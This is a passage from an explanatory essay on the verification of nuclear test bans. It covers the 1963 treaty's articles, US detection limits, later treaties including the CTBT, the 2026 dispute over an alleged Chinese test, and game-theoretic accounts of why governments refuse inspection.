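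Article I also limits underground explosions without banning them. A party may not set one off if it causes "radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits" of the state concerned. This rule suits a treaty without inspectors, because the evidence of a violation has to leave the country, and a neighbour can collect it from its own air. But the article sets no minimum amount, so on a literal reading, even a harmless trace of gas could be a violation.

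The treaty has no provisions for verification. It sets up no control posts, inspectors or data exchanges, and no commission to hear complaints. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had insisted on inspection for a comprehensive ban, accepted in July that inspection was "no longer applicable" to a treaty that allowed underground tests. Each government would monitor the others' compliance with its own instruments and did not have to share the readings.

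Article II brought back the veto, this time over amendments. Any party may propose an amendment, and a third of the parties can call a conference to consider it. But an amendment needs a majority that includes the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, a State Department account reproduced by Atomic Archive. So any one of the three could stop the others from extending the ban to underground tests.

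Article III opens the treaty to every state. This raised the old problem of governments that Washington did not recognise, and Kennedy had to assure the Senate that signing the treaty alongside one did not mean recognising it.

The treaty has no end date, and Article IV lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party makes that decision itself. With no body to punish cheating, the right to leave and resume testing was the only penalty the treaty offered. (Article V covers languages and deposit of the text.)

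### What the sensors could see

The instruments belonged mostly to the American Atomic Energy Detection System. According to Burr's *Documents on the U.S. Atomic Energy Detection System*, the air force set up an office in 1948 to run the system, and the office detected the first Soviet test the following year. The system used the methods that the experts had discussed at Geneva in 1958, such as air sampling and listening for pressure waves, but from outside the Soviet Union.

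The US detection system was designed to monitor the Soviet Union and was much weaker elsewhere. James Fisk, who led a panel of experts for the new Kennedy administration, wrote in March 1961 that it could miss an atmospheric explosion of a few hundred kilotons or more in a remote region (*Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 2*). He also wrote that it had essentially no ability to detect explosions at altitudes above 30 to 50 km.

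By 1963 there were plans to improve the detection system. The State Department's *Table, August 23* (1963) gives the smallest explosion, in kilotons, that the system would have a 60 to 90 percent chance of detecting and identifying. In the table, "programmed" means improvements already planned and "augmented" means further ones the government was considering, so the table partly describes equipment that did not yet exist.

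| Height of explosion | Soviet Union and China, programmed | Soviet Union and China, augmented | Remote regions, programmed | Remote regions, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 km | 5 | 5 | 200–500 | 40 |
| 20–50 km | 5–50 | 5–10 | 200 to thousands | 20–40 |
| 100–1,000 km | 2 | 2 | 100–1,000 | 20 |
| 10,000–100,000 km | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 300,000–1,000,000 km | 10–100 | 10 | 10–100 | 10 |

A secret Soviet test at home in the lower atmosphere would have been foolish above about five kilotons. A bomb more than ten times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima might have escaped notice over an empty stretch of southern ocean. But the Soviet Union would have had to send the bomb and measuring equipment there by ship or aircraft, which American intelligence might have noticed.

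The columns match far out in space because the country underneath makes no difference there. The moon, about 384,000 km away, falls in the last row. Officers who worried about Soviet tests behind the moon could fairly have objected that it would block the view.

Verification of the treaty's underwater ban relied on sound and seismic waves. Fisk wrote that the existing system had a 60 to 90 percent chance of detecting an explosion of half a kiloton to one kiloton near the Soviet Union, but that the chance of identifying it was uncertain. An explosion in mid-ocean also raised the problem of working out whose bomb it was.

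The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out the weaknesses in a secret paper, *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963). They estimated that the Soviet Union could get away with occasional tests of up to 20 kilotons high over the southern hemisphere, underwater tests of about a kiloton, an occasional very large test in space, and low-altitude tests up to a certain limit. The published transcript gives that limit as five megatons, almost certainly a slip for five kilotons, the figure in the August table.

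The Chiefs were at least as worried about proving a violation. Instrument readings might be enough for American experts, but the government would also have to persuade allies and neutral countries without revealing too much about the instruments, and justify leaving a popular treaty. The Chiefs said the American reaction to evidence of Soviet atmospheric tests that June had already shown the difficulty. Unless a violation was flagrant, they expected some ambiguity to remain.

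### Persuading the Senate

A survey published a week before the Moscow talks found that 73% of Americans cautiously supported a test-ban pact (Harris, 1963). Kennedy still needed the votes of two thirds of the Senate, and the Joint Chiefs had concluded in a July paper that a limited ban would be "militarily disadvantageous" and could be in the national interest only for overriding non-military reasons. If they had told the senators that, the treaty might well have failed.

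Kennedy sent the treaty to the Senate on 8 August. His *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963) said that it "prohibits only those nuclear tests that we ourselves can police". The August table shows that this was roughly true of explosions over Soviet territory but an exaggeration for remote oceans. His case did not depend on this claim, though, and he conceded that some illegal tests "might escape detection".

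His better argument was that such tests would not matter. Government agencies had reported that no testing by either side since 1959, including the largest bomb ever exploded, had substantially altered the strategic balance. If 200 open tests had not changed it, a few secret ones in the southern hemisphere were unlikely to do so. A government that wanted better weapons could also test them legally underground, so it had little reason to risk testing in secret. The United States had more experience of underground testing than any other country, and Kennedy promised to use it.

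The Joint Chiefs answered in their July paper that underground tests could not settle some questions. They wanted to know whether missiles in hardened silos would survive the electromagnetic pulse from a nearby explosion, and how well missile defences would work. They suspected that Soviet scientists had already learned more about both. If so, the balance might look stable until someone used the weapons. The argument concerned how much uncertainty about its deterrent the United States could accept, and better sensors would have resolved only part of it.

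Kennedy's reasoning also applied better to the superpowers than to other countries, because a country building its first weapon could gain a great deal from one undetected explosion. He mentioned that one test had been enough to complete the Hiroshima bomb, though the only test before Hiroshima was of the Nagasaki design.

The Chiefs agreed in August to support the treaty, on conditions known as the safeguards. They asked for a vigorous programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing at short notice, and better means of detecting violations. On 23 August, the date of the table, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, wrote to Richard Russell, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, to explain how the administration would meet these conditions. According to a classified letter published by the State Department,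 there was no sharp threshold between what the system could detect and what it could not. Kimball and Boese write that Kennedy agreed to the underground testing in exchange for the Chiefs' support.

Moscow may have felt cheated by the safeguards. The August memorandum on the background to Harriman's mission describes a tacit understanding that American officials had considered, under which the United States would hold back on underground tests unless the Soviets overdid theirs. According to one record, Llewellyn Thompson, the former ambassador to Moscow, had already offered this to the Soviet ambassador, but according to another, he only could offer it. If Thompson had made the offer, according to the memorandum, the Soviets must see the safeguards as a "low blow".

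Some senators worried that the treaty's phrase "any other nuclear explosion" might prevent the United States from using its weapons in a war. J. William Fulbright, who led the debate for the treaty, answered that it was "not a ban-the-bomb treaty", according to the Congressional Record's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Kennedy gave his own assurances in a letter of 10 September to the Senate's party leaders, Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen. Edward Teller testified that the treaty was a mistake. The Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, which was 14 more than the required two-thirds.

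## What did a ban on detectable tests achieve, and what did it leave out?

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain have not tested in the air, in space or under water since they signed the treaty. They went on testing underground, and the two superpowers tested more often than before. Published counts differ slightly, depending on whether they treat several bombs fired together as one test.

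| Country | Air, space and water, to August 1963 | Underground, to August 1963 | Underground, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 115 | 700 |
| Soviet Union | 220 | 2 | 495 |

The Americans averaged about 18 tests a year before the treaty and 24 a year from then until their last test in 1992. The Soviet average rose from about 16 to 18.

### Fallout and the states outside

The treaty did much better against fallout. A United Nations scientific committee estimates that the average person's yearly radiation dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at 0.11 millisieverts, about a twentieth of the dose from natural sources, and fell to about 0.005 by the end of the century. The peak came in 1963 because the superpowers had tested so heavily in 1961 and 1962, and dust in the upper atmosphere takes a year or more to come down. Fallout would have dropped after any pause, but the superpowers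 have now gone more than sixty years without testing in the atmosphere, whereas the pause that began in late 1958 lasted less than three.

France and China refused to sign. France set off more than 40 bombs in the air over Polynesia between 1966 and 1974. China exploded its first bomb 14 months after the Moscow signing, so isolation did not have the effect Harriman and Zhukov had hoped for. According to *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026), China carried out 45 tests in all, about half of them in the atmosphere, with the last atmospheric test in 1980. Together the two countries added roughly 30 megatons to the more than 400 that the three signatories had already exploded above ground.

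Neither country tried to hide its tests, so better sensors would have made no difference. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973, and the next year France announced that it would move its tests underground.

The signatories did not strictly follow the rule against debris crossing borders. In January 1965 a Soviet explosion meant to dig a reservoir in Kazakhstan sent radioactive dust as far as Japan. The United States asked for an explanation, and the Soviet Union replied that too little had escaped to count as a violation. American tests leaked as well, and neither government let the leaks endanger the treaty.

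The gap in coverage of remote oceans also mattered at least once. On 22 September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash, the usual sign of a nuclear explosion in the air, far out in the ocean south of Africa. A White House panel concluded the flash was probably not from a bomb. Many government scientists disagreed and suspected a test by Israel or South Africa, both parties to the treaty, and the question is still open.

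### Weapons work underground

The Joint Chiefs had doubted that underground tests could resolve questions about missile defence, but in November 1971 the Americans exploded nearly five megatons under Amchitka, an Alaskan island, to test the warhead of an interceptor missile. Designers also used underground tests to develop the small, light warheads that let one missile carry several bombs. The treaty did stop some work. Nobody has since exploded a bomb nearly as powerful as the Soviet one of 1961, and nobody could fully reproduce underground how a burst high in the atmosphere affects radar and radio.

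Some supporters of a comprehensive ban later argued that the treaty had lost them public support. Parents who had worried about fallout in their children's milk had much less reason to worry about underground tests in Nevada. The French case supports this argument. Protest and a lawsuit ended France's atmospheric tests, but France continued testing underground for another two decades.

People did sometimes campaign against underground tests. A protest movement grew up in Kazakhstan in 1989, though it too was a response to radioactive gas that had leaked from a test at Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site. The site closed in August 1991 after 456 tests, a figure from The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). France's last underground series, in 1995 and 1996, drew protests around the world.

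The treaty probably weakened the pressure for a comprehensive ban, but that pressure had not produced one between 1954 and 1963, when fear of fallout was at its height. Kennedy's promises to the Joint Chiefs may have done more to hurt the chances of a comprehensive ban, because they gave the weapons laboratories a large underground testing programme to defend.

### A limit of 150 kilotons

By the late 1960s seismologists could tell most underground explosions from earthquakes, so the original reason for leaving underground tests out of the 1963 ban had mostly gone. But the next agreement still allowed large ones. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. That is 30 times the five-kiloton limit that the experts had chosen in Geneva in 1958 and, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group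 (2026), a Californian earthquake-safety group, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit would not apply until March 1976, which gave both sides 21 months to finish their larger tests.

The governments could easily detect a 150-kiloton explosion, but they now had to measure it. An analyst in the United States had only the magnitude, and had to turn that into a yield with a formula that depends on the ground. Seismologists eventually settled on roughly these, for a test of Y kilotons:

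- Nevada: M = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
- Semipalatinsk: M = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

The hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much more of the seismic signal than the old, cold rock under Kazakhstan. A Soviet test at the legal limit of 150 kilotons would have had a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who used the Nevada formula would have estimated it at about 470 kilotons, three times the limit. American analysts corrected for the difference but disagreed about by how much, and from 1984 the Reagan administration accused Moscow of a "likely violation".

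Two visits in the summer of 1988 settled most of the argument. Soviet specialists measured an American test in Nevada, and American specialists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. They ran a cable down a hole beside the bomb and timed how fast the shock wave crushed it. They could then calculate the yield without knowing how the surrounding region carries seismic waves. A new protocol in 1990 made such measurements part of the treaty. It came into force that December, after the Soviet Union had carried out its last test on 24 October (Comănescu 2026, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*).

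### The treaty of 1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions everywhere, including underground. Negotiators in Geneva could not reach the consensus their rules required, mainly because India objected, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996 (*30 years later*, 2026, by IPPNW, a doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons).

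The treaty created something like the network that the 1958 experts had wanted. When complete, it will have 337 stations and laboratories to detect seismic waves, sound in the ocean, low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gas. Of these, 307 are certified and working, according to CTBTO (2026), the organisation in Vienna that runs the network. Russia finished the last of its 32 in 2023. Each host country operates its own stations, as Moscow had wanted in 1958, but the data go to Vienna and every signatory can see them.

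The inspection rules set no quota, and the accused government has no veto. A state that suspects a test may ask for an inspection, which needs the votes of 30 of the 51 members of an executive council. Inspectors may search up to 1,000 square kilometres, five times the area discussed in 1958, and the host may cover equipment unrelated to the complaint. In the autumn of 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed an inspection in Namibia. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, described the exercise in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, an interview with Chernenko for the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

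Nobody can hold a real inspection yet, because the treaty is not in force. All 44 named states must ratify it first, and nine are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Support is otherwise almost universal, with 188 signatures and 179 ratifications after Tonga joined in July 2026.

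Testing has nearly stopped all the same. The Korea Times reports fewer than 12 tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. The treaty doesn't fully explain this, since Moscow and Washington had already stopped testing by 1992. The United States also now checks its warheads with computer simulations and small experiments.

The halt in testing looks less secure than it did. In October 2025 President Trump said the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with others. Mikhail Ulyanov, a Russian envoy, said in November 2026 that Russia would respond in proportion if any country did. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three leaders promised that month to talk about reducing nuclear risks, but set no date.

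### How small a test can the network see?

The designers of the network aimed to detect an explosion equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT anywhere in the world. Floyd says it can now detect 500 tonnes, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb, and that this limit will keep falling but never get close to zero. Two researchers at the Livermore weapons laboratory, quoted by Liang (2026) in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, say the limit may be as low as a few tonnes at old test sites, where analysts can compare a new signal with recordings of earlier explosions.

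A government could raise these limits by decoupling its tests in large cavities. Liang cites a 2012 report from the US National Academies of Sciences, which put the largest recorded reduction in seismic signal at a factor of 70, in salt, and expected 20 to 40 in harder rock. Applied directly, the hard-rock factors would raise a 500-tonne limit to 10 to 20 kilotons. But by the Berkner Panel's figures, even a ten-kiloton test would need a cavity of 1.5 million cubic metres, so the realistic worry is much smaller tests.

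Small nuclear tests can still be useful. According to the same report, explosions under 100 tonnes help with safety tests and simple low-yield weapons, and those between 100 tonnes and a kiloton can help improve more advanced designs. A country that has done 45 tests would learn more from each new one than a country that has done a thousand.

### The accusation against China

DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, one of them on 22 June 2020, and had used decoupling to hide them (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He added that China was preparing for tests of "hundreds of tons". China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and said that Washington was inventing an excuse to resume its own tests.

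CTBTO answered the same day that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the day in question. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 9:18 Greenwich time at the Lop Nur test site, about 720 km away. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. CTBTO then confirmed two events at that time, 12 seconds apart, but said they were far too small for it to judge their cause.

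Independent seismologists were not convinced. NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, found that the mix of wave types was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak, only one station had recorded it well, and a small earthquake can produce the same pattern. The location is also uncertain. The two positions the CTBTO gave are about 60 km apart, and JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a commentary from a Japanese research institute, puts them well over 100 km from the test site.

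The event's possible size fits the American account but doesn't prove it. JIIA reports a NORSAR estimate of 3 to 15 tonnes, though NORSAR's head of seismology told Brumfiel that it might be tens of tons. If a cavity in rock had weakened the signal 20 to 40 times, the 3 to 15 tonne estimate would imply an explosion of 60 to 600 tonnes.

Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the network's records again with a more sensitive method, which looks for signals resembling those of past events. He found 30 small events in the region over three days, 12 of them on 22 June. Most came during working hours, which suggests mining. Kitov had only the date to go on, and no analyst has reviewed these detections, so they can't be used to identify the event Yeaw described. They show how many ordinary tremors monitors must distinguish from a suspected test.

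The US government may have better evidence than it has published. Yeaw would not say whether it had anything beyond the seismic readings. But the State Department's April 2025 arms control compliance report did not mention any such Chinese test, as The War Zone points out, though it did accuse Russia. The public evidence does not prove the accusation or rule it out.

The two governments may also disagree about what China promised. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert, told NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026) that the treaty doesn't define "explosion", and that China and Russia may think it permits very small chain reactions. A group of senior advisers to the CTBTO said in 2019 that all the signatories understood the limit to be zero.

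An inspection soon after the event might have settled the matter, but neither the accuser nor the accused has ratified the treaty that would allow one. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off ordinary explosives underground to learn how to detect smaller nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

### Drawing the line at what sensors can see

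The 1963 treaty banned roughly those tests that American instruments could detect, so each government could check compliance without anyone's permission, and there were few serious accusations in six decades. The 1996 treaty also bans explosions too small for any instrument to detect. A government that tests must keep its explosions very small and still risks exposure, but others may also suspect a government that hasn't tested, which has no easy way to clear itself.

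Banning only the tests that could be detected allowed negotiators to reach an agreement in ten days and ended most fallout. But testing moved underground, where the treaty still allowed it, much as AI developers might split up their work to stay below a limit on large training runs. Testers then became good at testing underground, which gave them more to lose from a ban on it. When other parties to the 1963 treaty called a conference in 1991 to extend the ban underground, the United States made clear that it would use its veto over amendments.

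The plan that Wadsworth and Tsarapkin nearly agreed on in 1960 might have avoided some of this, because it tied the halt in smaller tests to joint research on detecting them. The 1963 treaty had no such link, so when seismologists solved most of the detection problem a few years later, no government had to respond.

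## Was inspection the real obstacle or an excuse?

By the late 1960s seismologists could identify most underground tests from abroad, but the superpowers went on testing underground for another two decades. That casts some doubt on whether inspection had been the real obstacle to earlier agreements. Some political scientists think it was, because inspection strict enough to detect cheating would also have shown an enemy where to strike. Others think that one or both governments often didn't want an agreement and used arguments about inspectors as a respectable way to avoid one.

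### How much openness a deal can bear

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, try to explain why governments refuse to open themselves to inspection. Arms are expensive, so two rivals should be able to agree on the outcome that an arms race would produce and keep the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret, but Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a government can always let its rival inspect. If inspectors could go anywhere at any time, secret arming would be no more dangerous than open arming.

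Their model has two states in a dispute. The inspected state might arm in secret. The watching state can respond by attacking, building up its own forces, or offering better terms in the dispute in return for restraint. If the inspected state arms, the watching state finds out in any given period with probability *t*. Spies and satellites give some chance of detection without anyone's consent, and inspectors raise it.

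Suppose the two states have agreed that one of them will not arm. It will keep its promise if

δ[λ + *t*(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

The right side is the temptation to cheat. *G* is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than if it were caught and punished, λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces them, and *k* is the cost of the work. The discount factor δ, slightly below 1, makes next period's gains count slightly less than today's. The left side is what the cheater risks losing. *S* is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is the most the watching state can offer as a reward. The cheater loses the reward if it is caught, and also if it succeeds, because everyone then sees the new weapons.

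Suppose the weapons are worth 90 points, and the secret work uses up 2 points and has a 10 percent chance of success in a year. If the agreement saves 20 points and δ is 0.95, the watching state needs at least a 27 percent chance of detecting the work each year. That minimum rises to 49 percent if the weapons are worth 130 points, or to 74 percent if they are worth 90 but the work is twice as likely to succeed. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement, written here as *t*₁. A state that can reach it through remote detection doesn't need inspectors.

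If remote detection isn't good enough, the inspected state has to open up, and its visitors will learn other things as well. Let *a*(*t*) be what the watching state could expect from a war or an arms race once it knew what the inspectors knew. Let *b* be what the inspected state could expect if it threw the inspectors out and armed. If the disputed issue is worth 1 point a year for ever, an agreement can last only if

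1 + δ*a*(*t*) + *b* ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The right side is everything there is to share, now and in the future. The 1 on the left is this year's share, which the two states have already divided. As inspection becomes more thorough, *a*(*t*) grows, and eventually the two states could together expect more from breaking the agreement than the whole dispute is worth. No division of the gains would then satisfy both. Call the highest safe level of detection *t*₂. An agreement with inspectors is possible only if

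*t*₁ ≤ *t*₂

This formula expresses the transparency-security trade-off. It implies that if inspectors learned only whether the state was complying, *a*(*t*) would not rise, and an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

How far apart *t*₁ and *t*₂ are depends on the weapon and the country. A limit of a hundred warheads needs less checking than a ban. Coe and Vaynman also compare a ban on making bomb material with a ban on assembling it into weapons. Inspectors could check the first by visiting a few large plants, but they would need access to many military bases to check the second, because assembly is quick and easy to disguise. Secretive countries have more to lose from either kind of inspection.

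In Coe and Vaynman's model, the watching state sometimes misses real arming but never sees arming that isn't there. This simplification matters for the test-ban talks, where false alarms were most of the problem. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, though a high rate would make agreements harder to sustain.

### The Cold War evidence

Both governments understood the trade-off early. A 1951 CIA report, which Coe and Vaynman quote, said that more frequent and thorough inspection would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but carry a greater risk of "sensitive disclosures by the US". It also calculated which side would learn more. A paper written for the American arms control agency in 1963 concluded that Soviet leaders mainly worried that inspectors would find targets. Their second worry was political, since inspectors would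 be an authority on Soviet soil that Moscow didn't control.

The best evidence comes from comparing two similar proposals. In 1964 the United States suggested freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with inspectors to check. Moscow refused the inspectors, and American officials privately decided that they didn't want Soviet ones in their own factories. Eight years later the two governments signed the first SALT agreement, which had no inspectors. By then American satellites could count missile silos, though not the missiles themselves, so the agreement limited missile launchers, in silos and on submarines. Like the 1963 treaty, it covered things that the parties could observe from outside.

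Besides satellites, the balance of weapons had also changed. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in an appendix to the article that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers of weapons. By 1972 it had largely caught up. It might have refused a freeze in 1964 even if both sides had already had good satellites.

Their evidence is also mostly about what officials believed. That is sensible, because officials act on their beliefs, but it makes the theory hard to refute. When a government refuses inspection, there will nearly always be a document in which an official worries about spies, so it is much easier to show that the worry existed than that it caused the refusal.

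### The case for a pretext

Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, uses declassified American records to argue that the United States did not favour an agreement in 1955, although the two sides were close on the main terms by May. One source is a June memorandum from the Secretary of Defense to Eisenhower. Reagan administration officials refused to release much of it in 1982, and Evangelista obtained the full text only in 1989.

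Evangelista puts the argument in terms of two standard games from game theory. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side would most like to arm while the other disarms, but both prefer a mutual limit to an arms race. Verification helps there because it removes the chance to cheat. In Deadlock, at least one side prefers the arms race to the mutual limit. Inspection doesn't help then, because there is no agreement to protect. He thinks the talks of 1955 were a Deadlock, and that theorists who treat a state as a single actor miss the domestic pressure for arms.

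"Close" may be an overstatement, since Moscow and the Western governments still meant different things by unrestricted access that May, and a longer negotiation might have broken down over that difference. But the Americans left the talks before this could be tested, and Stassen's remark to Dulles that substantial disarmament was not in the American interest supports Evangelista's reading.

Coe and Vaynman's model nearly rules out a Deadlock. They assume that arming always wastes something, so some agreement must exist that would leave both sides better off. They add that even people who believe in nuclear superiority should want it as cheaply as possible. This argument holds if the states can compensate each other freely. In practice, Moscow would have had to accept permanent inferiority in exchange for concessions elsewhere, perhaps over Germany, and neither government could have proposed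 that.

Governments on both sides also made offers that they expected the other to refuse. SIPRI reports that one historian called this "onus-shifting". In SIPRI's example from the SALT talks, President Nixon told his chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known that the Soviets were unlikely to accept. Soviet calls for general and complete disarmament served much the same purpose.

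In 1984 the Defense Department wanted a chemical weapons treaty to give inspectors unimpeded access to all government facilities. According to Coe and Vaynman, the State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies objected that the United States should not propose terms it could not accept. Vice-President George Bush presented such a proposal to the other governments anyway. Coe and Vaynman concede that the United States sometimes made these offers insincerely, confident that a Soviet refusal would give it the moral high ground.

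SIPRI counts 22 American proposals on verification, 20 of which included some form of intrusive monitoring, and 9 Soviet ones, 6 of which did. The count doesn't show how many were serious. SIPRI judges that nobody can measure precisely how much was posturing, and that some of the disagreement was honest.

Opponents of a treaty can also raise the standard of proof. *Limiting the Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (*Science & Global Security*, 1993) argues that American opponents of a test ban did this in the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit. According to the article, they delayed a complete ban by misrepresenting the uncertainty in American measurements and then calling that uncertainty a fatal flaw in seismic verification.

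Nancy Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* (1999) makes a subtler argument. She follows the test-ban talks from Eisenhower to Clinton and finds that Washington's prevailing assumptions about verification shaped the domestic debate in ways that made a stable agreement harder to reach. This can happen even when everyone is sincere. Suppose most senators believe that a good treaty must make all cheating detectable. A supporter of a ban must then promise a certainty that no instrument can provide, while an opponent only has to describe one way to hide a test, such as exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity.

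Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic quarrels were hard to settle only because of the trade-off. Without it, the two governments could have ended these quarrels by accepting whatever inspection the most suspicious faction demanded. This argument works well for a senator who sincerely feared cheating, but it does not address General Taylor's wish to keep testing American weapons for reliability.

### Testing the two views

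If the trade-off was the real obstacle, we would expect governments to have agreed when remote detection was enough or when inspectors would have learned little, and to have lowered their inspection demands as instruments improved. If inspection was a pretext, we would expect a government to have raised a new objection when the other side met the old one, and better instruments to have made little difference.

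| Case | Fits the trade-off theory | Fits the pretext view | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Moscow would have revealed its uranium while Washington kept its bombs | Washington wanted to keep its bombs and Stalin wanted his own | Inspection was secondary |
| Disarmament talks and Open Skies, 1955 | Photographs would have given American bombers their targets | Washington withdrew terms that Moscow had accepted | Trade-off for the flights, pretext for the disarmament talks |
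| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Stations held few secrets and were on nobody's home territory | Both governments wanted the treaty | Both views predict agreement |
| Test ban, 1958 to 1963 | Washington lowered its quota as seismology improved, and the final treaty needed no inspectors | Moscow had refused a ban without inspectors in 1961 and 1962 | Inspection mattered, but so did reluctance |

The test ban is the hardest case for both views. Escorted visits to earthquake zones would have revealed little, so by Coe and Vaynman's criteria the trade-off should have been small. They could reply that Soviet leaders saw it differently, and Khrushchev did say that more than three visits would be espionage. But it is hard to see how a fourth visit would have endangered the Soviet Union if the first three would not. Fear of inspectors also cannot explain why he refused the limited ban in 1961 and 1962.

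American conduct in the same talks is hard to explain if inspection was only a pretext. A government that only wanted an excuse would not have cut its demand from 20 inspections to 7 over two years, or spent heavily on research that weakened its own argument for inspection.

Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, explains the timing of superpower agreements differently, by treating arms control as part of a wider effort to prevent war by containing challenges to American and Soviet dominance. This would explain the 1963 treaty, which Kennedy and Khrushchev both hoped would put pressure on China. It explains less well why the same two governments could not agree on the number of inspections six months earlier.

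### Three years without verification

The testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961 also bears on this question, because both sides stopped testing without any agreed verification. According to *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023), the Soviet Union announced on 31 March 1958 that it would stop if the United States and Britain did the same while they negotiated a treaty. All three governments hurried through many tests before the halt began, seven months after the announcement. It lasted nearly three years, under two American presidents.

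The moratorium covered underground tests, which Washington said it could not give up by treaty without inspectors. Remote detection of small underground explosions was so poor that Coe and Vaynman's condition suggests someone would have cheated. As far as anyone knows, the Soviet Union did not, and it conducted its first underground test only after the moratorium ended.

The moratorium probably lasted because it committed nobody to much. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. A government that could leave whenever it liked had little reason to risk cheating, and whichever side resumed first would have to explain itself to a world worried about fallout, so *G* in the model was small.

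This makes the American position less inconsistent than it looks. Under a permanent treaty, the weapons laboratories would have lost staff and the test sites would have decayed, so a rival that had secretly kept testing, or was ready to start again, would have had a bigger advantage than during a pause. Washington could reasonably ask for more verification for a treaty than for a pause.

Some American officials disliked the moratorium for reasons other than inspection. In June 1955 Eisenhower approved advice that a moratorium on hydrogen bomb tests would not be in the American interest except as part of a wider disarmament agreement. In the winter before the moratorium, Lewis Strauss told the National Security Council that suspending tests for about two years would seriously harm American work on small weapons. That harm would come from stopping American tests, whether or not the Soviet Union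 cheated.

The Soviet Union ended the moratorium openly, but it must have begun preparing for the huge series of tests that followed while its delegates were still negotiating in Geneva. The planned control posts would have given no warning, because seismographs can detect a test only once the bomb explodes. To see the preparations, inspectors would have needed access to test ranges and weapons plants, where they would also have learned far more about the Soviet arsenal.

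McDonnell blames the collapse of the moratorium on doubts about verification, domestic pressure to resume testing and each side's wish to win over public opinion. He concludes from this and two other cases that nuclear cooperation between rivals is more likely to last when cheating is hard to hide. The moratorium is weak support for that, because cheating underground would have been fairly easy to hide, yet nobody seems to have tried it, and the arrangement ended because one government decided to resume testing.

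### What changed in 1986 and 1987

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. It allowed on-site inspections in the Soviet Union, including a permanent American inspection post at the gate of a missile factory. After four decades of Soviet refusals, either the technology of inspection or the politics must have changed.

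The treaty grew out of an offer that may not have been serious. In November 1981 President Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the Soviet Union would remove missiles already in place and the United States would not deploy missiles it had yet to build. According to Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, some administration officials later said the proposal was designed to fail so that the American deployment could go ahead. Others denied this but agreed that the offer was a response to the anti-nuclear movement.

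In the first round of talks, the Americans demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". When the Soviets began to accept intrusive inspection, the Americans reconsidered. The CIA recommended dropping on-site inspection altogether. Critics called the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into the factory that made the breakfast cereal. In April 1987, Gorbachev offered more access than the Americans were prepared to allow at home.

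Technology solved part of this problem. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which came from the same factory and had an almost identical first stage. Inspectors who opened every container would have seen the details of a missile that the Soviet Union was entitled to keep. The Americans developed an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage through the container wall. It could show that a missile was not an SS-20 while revealing little else about it. In the notation above, the scanner raised *t* while barely raising *a*(*t*).

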